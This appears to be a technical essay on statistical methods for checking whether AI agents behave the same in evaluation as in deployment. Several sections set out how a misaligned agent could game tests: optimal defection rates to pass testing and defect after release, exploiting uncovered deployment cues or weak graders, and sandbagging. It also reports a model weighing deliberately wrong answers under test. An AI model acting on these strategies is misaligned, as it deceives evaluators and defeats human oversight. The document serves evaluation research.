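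The paper also tests a form of training that penalises representations from which a probe can read the setting. In two open-weight models, this training reduced failures that depended on the setting, without measurable loss of performance. But some failures returned as the penalty increased, and in other cases the probe could still read the setting after the bad behaviour had stopped. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims only that the training makes such behaviour harder to implement.

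Monitoring an agent in use avoids most of these assumptions because the data come directly from deployment. A trigger present in 5% of sessions would produce its first violation after 20 sessions on average, and within 59 sessions with 95% probability. A small supervised release could therefore expose an agent that had passed 2,000 tests. But monitoring detects a violation only after it has happened, so it suits only harms that reviewers can notice and reverse.

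### A game between tester and agent

So far the trigger has been a fixed feature of the agent, but Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, let the agent take the test into account when choosing how to behave. Their model applies even if the agent doesn't plan consciously, because selection can produce the same pattern. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to eliminate fast-replicating digital organisms by measuring replication in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during those episodes.

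In the game, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never defects (writes insecure code) in a test. An aligned agent always complies. If a misaligned agent defected at a fixed rate of 1%, it would pass with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, so a pass would be excellent evidence of alignment. But a misaligned agent that recognises every test complies in all of them and defects after release, so the tests provide no evidence about its intentions.

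The interesting case lies between these, where the tests are so realistic that the agent cannot distinguish them from deployment at all. It must then use one probability of defecting, d, in both settings. Suppose it gains 1 from each defection after release, and nothing from complying or from staying unreleased. With N = 1,000 tests, its expected payoff is the chance of passing times the expected number of later defections:

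(1 − d)^N × 10,000d.

Raising d increases the reward after release but lowers the chance of getting there. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − d = Nd, so the best choice is d = 1/(N + 1) = 1/1,001, or about one defection per 1,000 opportunities. The chance of passing is then

(1 − 1/1,001)^1,000 = (1,000/1,001)^1,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%,

because (1 + 1/N)^N approaches e, about 2.718, as N grows. After release, the agent defects about 10 times in 10,000 uses.

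Running more tests leaves the agent's 37% chance of passing almost unchanged, because the agent responds by defecting less often. With 10,000 tests, it would still pass about 37% of the time, but would then defect only about once in 10,000 uses. Realistic tests therefore limit the damage even from an agent that passes them.

The 37% depends on the assumption that complying after release is worth exactly nothing to the agent. Kovařík and colleagues give a general formula for the best d when complying has some other value, and small changes in that value alter the answer a great deal:

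| Value of one compliant use, if one defection is worth 1 | Best d | Chance of passing | Defections in 10,000 uses after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.20% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the agent values ordinary work just enough that the risk of losing it outweighs any gain from defecting. The 37% is best read as an illustration, since nobody knows these values for a real agent.

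The result also depends on the agent never being able to recognise deployment. Suppose that 1% of real uses contain something that could not occur in a test, which is a failure of coverage. The agent's best policy is then to comply whenever it is unsure and defect only on that 1%. It passes every test and defects about 100 times after release, and adding more tests of the same kind makes no difference. With 1,000 tests, this policy becomes the best one once about 1 use in 1,000 is recognisable. If the agent can instead recognise tests, it may treat the absence of any sign of a test as evidence of real use and defect, so a less obvious test can catch it.

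A misaligned agent can also exploit a grader that misses some harm. Kovařík and colleagues model this by adding an option to "pretend", in which the agent does whatever serves its aims without risking detection. A misaligned agent then never truly complies, because pretending serves its aims better and carries no extra risk. They also warn against concluding from the simple game that a large enough test set can make harm arbitrarily small. The release rule is also unrealistic, because even well-meaning agents make mistakes. If a company tolerates some violations, a misaligned agent can hide its own among them.

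Misaligned agents might also hide their capabilities by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, for instance to avoid being found too dangerous to release. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models this as a sequence of choices between more and less dangerous actions. The evaluator stops the agent if its total danger score reaches a threshold, and otherwise releases it to act freely for a further period. In this model, an agent that maximises its total reward will often hold back during the test.

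Dyer and colleagues try to detect this by comparing how probable the observed scores would be for an optimal sandbagger and for an agent that is simply incapable. In simulations, this likelihood-ratio test separated the two almost perfectly when the safety threshold was lenient. It was almost useless under the strictest threshold when the agent expected even 100 free steps after a 50-step test, because the sandbagger had to imitate incapacity closely to survive. The method also assumes that the evaluator can write down the score distributions for both kinds of agent. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated agent might foresee the test and sandbag in some other way.

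### Worst cases and likely cases

An obvious objection to the proofs is that they concern the worst agent anyone could construct. They don't establish how often training produces such an agent, which Srivastava lists among the paper's limitations. Nobody has given a reason to expect ordinary training to produce agents whose triggers are set by a hash function. The same kind of argument would also undermine tests of bridges, since a bridge that holds every tested load might fail under an untested one. Engineers accept those tests because they know how steel behaves, and they use that knowledge as the bridge assumption that links tested loads to untested ones.

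Developers know far less about how trained agents generalise. A harmful trigger does not have to be contrived. It can be anything that real work contains and test scenarios lack, because the two-agent argument requires a trigger that is rare in tests and common in deployment. An agent has this kind of trigger if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, and models do sometimes recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7 inferred that it was being tested for deployment readiness and considered giving wrong answers on purpose, before deciding to answer correctly. Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned Llama model shows only that standard training methods can produce such test-dependent behaviour when someone sets out to produce it.

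How much a clean test should reassure a developer therefore depends on how common such agents are, and none of these theorems estimates that. In the trigger example, if agents without the trigger never commit violations, the expected violation rate in deployment after 2,000 clean runs is about 0.004% when one agent in 1,000 has the trigger and about 0.4% when one in ten does.

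## Statistical tests of whether behaviour is the same in both settings

With even a few hundred real sessions, a developer can start to check whether behaviour is the same in both settings instead of assuming it. The developer can compare overall violation rates, rates within each kind of task, or the coefficients of a model of the agent's choices. The most familiar tests look for a difference, but failing to find one does not show that behaviour is the same.

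### One shared rate or two

The likelihood of a rate r is the probability of the observed data if r were the true rate. For x violations in n independent runs, its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

ℓ(r) = x log r + (n − x) log(1 − r).

A likelihood-ratio test fits the data twice, once with a single rate for both settings and once with a separate rate for each. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Its statistic is

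Λ = 2 × [log-likelihood with separate rates − log-likelihood with a shared rate].

If the true rates are equal and the samples are large, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters, which is one here, so Λ exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

In the constructed example, the office agent has 20 violations in 2,000 sandbox sessions and 4 in 2,000 deployment sessions. If both settings share one rate, the estimate is 24 in 4,000, or 0.6%. The log-likelihood is −146.71 with the shared rate and −140.86 with separate rates of 1.0% and 0.2%, so Λ ≈ 11.7. If the rates were equal, Λ would be this large about 6 times in 10,000, so the crude rates almost certainly differ. After the first 400 deployment sessions, Λ was 1.1, a value it would exceed about 30% of the time if the rates were equal.

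The chi-squared approximation is rough when there are few violations. It also fails when the simpler model puts a parameter at the edge of its possible range. *Unequal Voices* (2025) notes this problem in a test of whether items fall into one hidden group or two, because the one-group model sets the second group's share to zero, the lowest value it can take. A developer would have the same problem when testing whether the agent switches to a second mode of behaviour in a small share of sessions. The developer can avoid the approximation by simulating data from the simpler model and seeing how large Λ gets.

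### Several coefficients at once

The choice model in the constructed example had two coefficients, an intercept a and an effect b of the task being uncompletable. To test both together, the developer fits the model separately in each setting and calculates the Wald statistic

W = (θ_s − θ_d)ᵀ (V_s + V_d)⁻¹ (θ_s − θ_d),

where θ_s and θ_d are the lists of estimated coefficients, and V_s and V_d contain their estimated variances and covariances. With a single coefficient, W is the squared difference divided by its squared standard error. The degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients under test.

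For the office agent, W is about 0.40 on two degrees of freedom, and the likelihood-ratio version is 0.46. Both are far below the 5% threshold of 5.99. After adjusting for the kind of task, there is no evidence that the agent responds differently in deployment, even though its crude rates differ clearly between the two settings.

That result depends heavily on one violation, the only one on an uncompletable task in deployment. Without it, the estimate of b would diverge to minus infinity with an enormous standard error, and the Wald test would be useless. The likelihood-ratio test would still work, so it is safer for rare behaviours.

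When the outcome is a quantity, such as the number of tool calls in a session, the traditional tool is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. It fits one linear regression to all the data and one to each setting, then compares the sums of squared errors (RSS):

F = [(RSS_all − RSS_s − RSS_d) / k] / [(RSS_s + RSS_d) / (n_s + n_d − 2k)],

where k is the number of coefficients. A large F means that separate regressions fit much better than a shared one. The test assumes that the errors vary equally in both settings. Real sessions are probably more varied than sandbox runs, and a Wald test with robust standard errors does not need that assumption.

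### Testing for equivalence

Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, that researchers often treat a non-significant difference as proof of no effect. After 400 sessions, the office agent's sandbox and deployment rates differ by 0.5 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. These data are consistent with equal rates, but also with a sandbox rate one percentage point above the deployment rate.

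No test can show that two rates are exactly equal, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. Data can show only that the difference is smaller than some amount that matters. The evaluator therefore declares an equivalence margin δ in advance and tries to reject two hypotheses:

- The sandbox rate is below the deployment rate by δ or more.
- The sandbox rate is above the deployment rate by δ or more.

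This is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. If each test has a 5% error rate, the procedure's error rate is at most 5%, with no correction for running two tests. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a short proof. If the true difference is δ or more, at least one of the two hypotheses being tested is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting both, which cannot be more likely than rejecting the true one, and that happens at most 5% of the time.

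The evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the difference, which leaves 5% beyond each end, and claims equivalence if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares two ways of running a control policy, uses the same interval to classify results as equivalent if the interval lies inside the margin, different if it lies wholly outside, and inconclusive otherwise.

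| Comparison | Sandbox minus deployment, in points | 90% interval | Chance of a larger Λ if rates are equal | Verdict at ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, first 400 sessions | 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 30% | Inconclusive |
| All tasks, 2,000 sessions | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.06% | Inconclusive |
| Uncompletable tasks, 2,000 sessions | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 | 53% | Inconclusive |
| Ordinary tasks, 2,000 sessions | 0.04 | −0.2 to 0.3 | 80% | Equivalent |

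After 2,000 sessions, the crude rates differ, but the developer cannot tell whether the difference exceeds half a percentage point. Most violations occur on uncompletable tasks, and the developer has seen only 100 sessions with such tasks in deployment, too few to show that the rates for these tasks are equal.

The table uses the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are only one or two violations. *When One Step Is Enough* instead uses Newcombe's score-interval method for matched runs. For uncompletable tasks, the version for independent samples gives a quite different interval, −2.6 to 1.9 points, but supports the same conclusion.

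TOST also works for coefficients. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* applied it to the estimates and standard errors from fitted models. For the office agent, the two estimates of b differ by 0.36, with a 90% interval from about −1.9 to 2.6. The effect of an uncompletable task on the odds of a violation could therefore be anywhere from almost fourteen times smaller to almost seven times larger in deployment than in the sandbox. The joint Wald test did not detect a difference, but it had little chance of detecting one with these data.

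### When only one direction matters

If a developer doesn't mind the agent behaving better in deployment than in the sandbox, one of the two tests is enough. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication study of brain stimulation, used a single one-sided test because earlier results made only negative effects interesting.

For the office agent, the test is whether the deployment rate could exceed the sandbox rate by 0.5 points or more. After 400 sessions, the upper end of the simple interval for that excess is 0.2 points, so the agent appears to pass. Newcombe's method puts the upper end at 0.55 points, so the agent narrowly fails. With only two violations in deployment, the result depends on which approximation is used. After 2,000 sessions, both methods put the upper end at about −0.4 points, so the agent passes easily.

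### The region of practical equivalence

The Bayesian version replaces the tests with the probability that the difference falls within the margin, which Bayesians call the region of practical equivalence. The developer calculates this probability from the posterior distribution of the difference. One common rule is to accept equivalence if it is at least 95%.

With flat priors, which treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that the crude rates are within 0.5 points of each other is about 56% after 400 sessions and 12% after 2,000. When the task types are compared separately after 2,000 sessions, the probability is about 28% for uncompletable tasks and 96% for ordinary ones. These figures are easier to use in a decision than "inconclusive", because they distinguish a comparison that could go either way from one where the rates probably differ by more than 0.5 points.

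Bayesian estimates also depend on the prior. One violation in 100 uncompletable sessions is a rate of 1.0%, but a flat prior raises the estimate to about 2.0%. A flat prior is not neutral for rare misbehaviour, because it assigns as much probability to rates between 50% and 51% as to rates between 0% and 1%.

### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose both settings have the same true rate r. The number of runs needed in each setting to show equivalence within ±δ is approximately

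n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2r(1 − r) / δ².

For a 5% error rate in each one-sided test, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of correctly showing equivalence, z₂ is 1.28. At a rate of 1% and a margin of ±0.5 points,

n = 8.56 × 0.0198 / 0.000025 ≈ 6,800.

The constructed example has 2,000 in each setting. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement, to about 27,000.

Even these figures assume that the settings are identical. If the true deployment rate were 0.75%, the difference would be within the margin, but the developer would need about 17,000 sessions in each setting to show that. The requirement also applies separately to each context that needs its own test. If uncompletable tasks make up 5% of deployment, collecting 6,800 of them takes 136,000 deployment sessions.

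### Choosing a margin for rare harms

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin chosen as well as on the data. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert references. Eight of the models scored similarly, and all 28 pairs of them were equivalent within ±5 points, but only 24 pairs were equivalent within ±3.

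Medical researchers can set the margin without using the data being tested. For lower back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* reports a threshold of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, the smallest change at which patients begin to say they feel slightly better. For an agent, the margin would be the smallest change in a violation rate that would alter the decision to release it. That depends on the severity of the violation and the number of sessions. In 100,000 sessions a month, an increase of half a percentage point means 500 more violations, which might be tolerable for misnamed files but not for leaked payroll records.

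A fixed margin in percentage points becomes meaningless as rates fall. The office agent passed at ±0.5 points on ordinary tasks, where its sandbox rate was 0.2%. But a deployment rate of 0.7%, three and a half times as high, would have been exactly on the margin. A ratio margin avoids this by requiring, for instance, that neither rate be more than twice the other. When violations are rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio depends almost entirely on the numbers of violations x_s and x_d:

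standard error ≈ √(1/x_s + 1/x_d).

With a factor-of-two margin, the same error rate and the same power, each setting must yield about 36 violations on average, whatever the rate.

| True rate in both settings | Runs per setting for ±0.5 points | Runs per setting for a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,800 | 3,600 |
| 0.2% | 1,400 | 18,000 |
| 0.01% | 70 | 360,000 |

In the bottom row, the fixed margin requires only 70 runs, too few to expect a violation. The test is easy there because it no longer measures anything useful. On a ratio scale, the office agent's ordinary tasks fail the test. The sandbox rate is 1.3 times the deployment rate, with a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 5.7. For all tasks after 2,000 sessions, the ratio is 5, with an interval from 2.0 to 12, so the result changes narrowly from inconclusive to different.

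For the rarest harms, 36 violations would be catastrophic, so a developer cannot let that many occur to get a sample. The developer can instead test a more frequent precursor, such as attempts that a permission control blocks, but then needs separate evidence that the precursor predicts the harm.

*Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* sets its margin by the "small telescopes" rule, as the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. This is reasonable for judging whether the original evidence was convincing, but it would be a bad rule for misbehaviour, because a smaller sandbox study would give a wider margin.

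Another approach is to measure how much behaviour varies when a task changes in ways that don't matter. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) measures the gap between a model's response rate for a new query and the closest of its rates for many harmless rewordings of an original query. An evaluator could similarly test whether the deployment rate is further from the sandbox rates than rewording the tasks would explain. The variation from rewording gives a minimum for the margin, since a smaller margin would flag trivial changes, but it does not show how much difference is safe.

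Alongside their chosen margin, developers should publish the smallest one at which equivalence would hold, so that readers with stricter needs can apply their own. For example, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one system was equivalent to a reference model within the declared margin of ±5 points, and that the smallest margin for another was ±12. For the office agent, the smallest margins are about 1.2 points for the crude rates, 2.6 for uncompletable tasks and 0.3 for ordinary ones.

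### Testing many behaviours

A developer who tests 20 independent behaviours for a difference at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of them differs between the two settings. Holm's correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by comparing the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

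*NOLLI* (2026) uses equivalence tests with Holm's correction and a margin of ±10 points to compare language models' accuracy on English and Korean puzzles. All 12 models that scored above the floor were equivalent across the two languages. Four of them also showed a statistically significant difference, of at most 4.8 points. These findings can both hold because a large sample can detect a difference that is too small to matter. *Sensei*, a method for planning studies of cell types, gives the example of a 0.01% change in a proportion.

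A developer who claims that all 20 behaviours are equivalent does not have to correct for multiple tests, for the same reason that the error rate of TOST stays at 5%. But the joint test can have very little power. If each test has an 80% chance of succeeding and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is about 1%. The developer must therefore plan for much larger samples or combine the behaviours into one rate, which can hide changes in opposite directions.

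### Runs that are not independent

All the calculations so far treat each run as a separate piece of evidence. If runs come in groups of m that resemble one another, the variance of the estimated rate grows by the design effect

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two runs in the same group.

The most common grouping is repeated runs of one task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with tools that always gave the same response to the same input. The models usually called the same tools in the same order but often with different inputs, especially when the request was ambiguous. Yagubyan acknowledges that the analysis should have treated tasks as random effects, meaning as a sample from a wider population of tasks. If a sandbox ran 100 tasks 20 times each and ρ were 0.3, the design effect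 would be 6.7, and the 2,000 runs would carry as much information as about 300 independent ones.

Interaction between agents is another source of grouping. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, created groups of eight agents from one model, with identical instructions and sampling settings. Half of each group received one private brief about a budget decision and half received another. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds, while others did not interact. Before and after, every agent answered a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget.

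In two scenarios, the questionnaire scores of agents that had talked changed by about 1.68 and 1.63 points in total across five traits, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for agents that had not. The difference was still significant in both scenarios when Zheng and colleagues treated each group as one observation, comparing eight groups with five. Conversation may not be the main cause, though, because the scores of agents that generated a similar amount of text alone changed by 1.45 and 1.43 points, which was not clearly distinguishable from the change in agents that had talked.

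A shift in the average answer does not by itself make agents in a group resemble one another. ρ measures that resemblance directly, and it ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the highest value, counting the eight agents as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of 1.91, so 2,000 such runs would give about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. At the lowest value, it would not overstate the sample size. These correlations are for personality scores, and correlations for violations could be higher or lower. Still, Zheng and colleagues give good reason to calculate uncertainty from whole groups when agents share a history. In deployment, sessions can also share a user, a company's files or a temporary software fault, and a developer should group them by what they share.

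### Equivalence tests across test configurations

The most extensive use of equivalence testing on model safety is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A scaffold is another name for a harness. Gringras asked whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold inside one. The study covered six models, each from a different developer: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

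- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool use, here with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusal of unsafe requests but not safe ones (XSTest and OR-Bench), and resistance to agreeing with a user's opinion (sycophancy). After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. Gringras registered the hypotheses and a margin of ±2 points before collecting the data, choosing 2 points as the smallest difference that might affect a deployment decision.

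Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. A Wald test rejected the hypothesis that all four rates were equal (statistic 262, three degrees of freedom). The rates under ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each differed significantly from the rate for direct answers, but both were equivalent to it within a margin of ±2 percentage points.

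The separate benchmarks are less reassuring. The table gives each scaffold's change in the safe-response rate, in percentage points, with a 90% interval.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3), equivalent | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3), equivalent | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3), equivalent | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |
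| Sycophancy | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7), equivalent | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3), inconclusive | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1), inconclusive |

Of the 12 comparisons, only 4 are equivalent, 6 lie wholly outside the equivalence margin, and 2 are inconclusive. The multi-agent scaffold looked equivalent on average because a gain on TruthfulQA partly offset a large fall on BBQ.

Averaging across models can hide opposite changes, even on a single benchmark. On sycophancy, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average by only 0.2 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A Wald test strongly rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models alike, so an equivalence result for one model is poor evidence about another.

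Some of the changes are partly measurement artifacts. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options from the partial questions. Restoring them on a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Under the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on BBQ fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose text contained the answer, but rose slightly on those where the right response was that nobody could tell, so the overall fall was not simply an increase in bias. In a follow-up, strict instructions to check for bias made models say "cannot be determined" more often when the text contained the answer.

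Gringras also shows that dependence can narrow an interval as well as widen it. Every configuration received the same questions, so Gringras could compare answers question by question. The 95% interval for ReAct's average effect was −1.2 to −0.2 points with this matching and −1.7 to 0.2 without it. Developers rarely have such matched pairs across sandbox and deployment unless they re-run real sessions in the sandbox.

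The study compares test configurations only with one another, not with deployment. All four configurations used fixed benchmark questions, and none of the main scaffolds was a production system. Gringras also tried three frameworks that developers use in real products, but with only 50 questions per configuration. Showing equivalence within ±2 percentage points at a safe-response rate of 90% would take about 3,900 independent questions per configuration.

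## When evaluation and deployment data can be pooled

In the first weeks after release, a developer usually has many sandbox runs and few real sessions. Pooling means estimating one parameter from both sources. If the parameter is the same in both settings, the pooled estimate is more precise than one from either source alone. If it differs, a large sandbox sample can pull the estimate away from the parameter's deployment value while narrowing the estimate's interval. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives one source less weight.

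Most pooling methods come from medicine, where researchers often supplement a small trial with older trials or patient records. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reviews 218 methods and concludes that none is best in every situation. The calculations below adapt a few of these methods to the constructed office agent.

### What full pooling requires

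Adding the sandbox and deployment counts together gives a valid estimate under four conditions:

- Both samples measure the same parameter.
- The same agent produced both, with the same harness and system prompt. A silent model update after release would break this condition.
- Both settings use the same definition of a violation, and the grader is equally accurate in both.
- The developer knows how reviewers chose the sessions they read.

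The overall violation rate usually differs between the sandbox and deployment because it depends on the mix of contexts. After 2,000 deployment sessions, crude pooling gives a rate of 0.6%, which matches neither the sandbox's 1.0% nor deployment's 0.2%. The pooled rate also depends on the number of sandbox runs. With 20,000 runs at the same sandbox rate, it would be 0.93%.

Rates within each kind of task are better candidates for pooling. The pooled data contain 5 violations in 2,900 ordinary tasks (0.17%) and 19 in 1,100 uncompletable ones (1.7%). Weighting these rates by the deployment shares of 95% and 5% gives an overall estimate of 0.25%. Its standard error is about 0.076 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the deployment data alone.

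Evaluation and deployment data can be pooled only if, within each kind of task, the agent behaves the same way in both settings. In *Externally Controlled Trials*, a review of trials that borrow patients from outside sources, Zhu, Izem and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish differences in mix (covariate shift) from differences in behaviour (outcome drift).

A developer can also pool one coefficient of a choice model and estimate the others separately, so that the baseline violation rate can still differ between settings. For the office agent, the effect b of an uncompletable task was 2.2 in the sandbox and 1.9 in deployment. Averaging the two with inverse-variance weights gives 2.1, with a standard error of 0.63, compared with 1.16 from the deployment data alone.

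Reviewers rarely read every session, so the estimate has to account for how sessions were selected. Suppose software flags 100 of 2,000 sessions, and reviewers read all of these and a random 10% of the remaining 1,900. They find 3 violations among the flagged sessions and 1 among the other 190. Each unflagged session they read represents ten, so the estimate is (3 + 10)/2,000, or 0.65%. Dividing the 4 violations by the 290 sessions reviewed would give 1.4%, and dividing by all 2,000 would give 0.2%. If reviewers instead read whatever users complained about, the developer would not know how much weight to give each session.

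### When the grader is less accurate in one setting

Language models often grade transcripts, and evaluators can correct for grading errors using the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts showing the behaviour that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of transcripts without it that the grader leaves unflagged. Evaluators typically measure both once, on a hand-labelled sample, and then reuse the values.

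A grader's accuracy can depend on the transcript. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites, without re-running it, an earlier analysis in which three graders had to recognise successful runs by web agents. Their sensitivity fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of transcripts to 18–48% on the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long transcripts differ in other ways too.

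A drop like that could create an apparent gap between settings or hide a real one. Suppose the office agent's true violation rate on uncompletable tasks is 1.8% in both settings, but sensitivity falls from 88% in the sandbox to 36% in deployment because real sessions are longer. With no false alarms, the measured rates would be 1.6% and 0.65%, so the agent would seem to behave better in real use. If its true deployment rate were 4.4%, the measured rate would be 1.6% in both settings, and an equivalence test with enough data would lead to the wrong conclusion that the true rates are the same.

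Ameur and colleagues derive the error exactly. Let θ be the true rate in deployment, s₀ and t₀ the sensitivity and specificity measured on the hand-labelled sample, and s and t their averages in deployment. With plenty of data, the corrected rate differs from θ by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

Their paper compares different agents, but the same algebra applies to one agent in two settings. For rare behaviours, θ is close to zero, so the specificity term is usually the larger one. At a true rate of 0.2%, a fall in sensitivity from 88% to 36% lowers the corrected estimate by about 0.12 percentage points. A fall in specificity from 99.9% to 99.5% raises it by about 0.45 points, more than twice the true rate.

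Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit, in which people label a sample of sessions drawn with known probabilities. The estimate starts from a prediction for every session and adds an adjustment from each audited session, divided by that session's chance of selection. This estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. With audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

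These results concern success rates, which are far higher than most misbehaviour rates. If 0.2% of sessions contained a violation, auditing a random 10% of 2,000 sessions would find one less than half the time, so the developer would need to audit suspicious sessions at a higher rate. Anyone who checks the results repeatedly also needs wider intervals. In 200 simulated audits, ordinary intervals recalculated after every session contained the true value at every check only 54% of the time. Intervals designed for continuous checking contained it at every check in 99.5% of the audits, provided that the agent did not change.

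### When a biased source still reduces error

Suppose the measurements are comparable but the true rates differ by a gap g. Pooling may still be worthwhile if it reduces random error more than it adds bias. The usual criterion is mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, which equals the variance plus the squared bias.

Let V_d and V_s be the variances of the deployment and sandbox estimates. If the sandbox gets weight w and deployment gets 1 − w, the mean squared error for the deployment rate is

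(1 − w)²V_d + w²(V_s + g²),

as Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, write for a company combining a new experiment with an old one. Precision weighting sets w = V_d/(V_d + V_s), which turns the error into

V_dV_s/(V_d + V_s) + V_d²g²/(V_d + V_s)².

Deployment data alone have an error of V_d. Subtracting V_dV_s/(V_d + V_s) from V_d leaves V_d²/(V_d + V_s), which is the most that pooling can save. The bias term is smaller than this saving exactly when

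g² < V_d + V_s.

Precision-weighted pooling helps when the true gap is less than the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, which is the square root of V_d + V_s.

After 400 sessions, the break-even gap for the office agent's crude rates is about 0.42 percentage points. The observed gap is slightly larger, at 0.5 points, but too uncertain to show whether pooling would help. After 2,000 sessions, the break-even gap is 0.24 points and the observed gap is 0.8, which is clear evidence against pooling the crude rates. Within task types, the observed gaps are still below break-even, at 0.04 points against a break-even of 0.17 for ordinary tasks and 0.8 against 1.1 for uncompletable ones.

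Precision weighting does not account for the gap, g. Zhang and colleagues show that the best weight for the second source is V_d/(V_d + V_s + g²), and that this weight reduces the error however large the gap. But the reduction can be small. If the office agent's true crude rates were 1.0% in the sandbox and 0.2% in deployment, the best weight for 2,000 sandbox runs alongside 400 deployment sessions would be about 7%, and it would lower the mean squared error by about 7%. Precision weighting would give the sandbox data half the weight and make the error 3.7 times as large as with deployment data alone. The developer would also need to know g to calculate the best weight, and could then subtract g from the sandbox rate instead.

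### Testing first and then pooling

Testing whether the rates differ, and pooling only if the test finds no difference, works poorly because the gaps that matter are too small to detect reliably. At the break-even gap of one standard error, a 5% test finds a difference only 17% of the time. *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023) traces a version of this pooling rule to the statistician Frederick Mosteller in 1948.

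The table below shows the consequences when the two estimates are equally precise and normally distributed. It gives errors as multiples of the mean squared error from deployment data alone.

| True gap, in standard errors of the difference | Chance that the test detects it | Error if always pooling | Error if testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
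| 3 | 85% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 8.5 | 1.1 |

Testing first limits the error from a large gap, but it does worse than ignoring the sandbox at every gap in the table except zero. It is also most likely to pool the data when deployment data are scarcest. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2024), in *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, describe this as a major problem with the approach in medicine, because a small trial seldom has enough power to reject biased outside data. For the office agent, likewise, the likelihood-ratio test finds no difference after 400 sessions, so the developer would pool the counts and report 0.92%. The test rejects equal rates only after many more sessions have shown a deployment rate near 0.2%.

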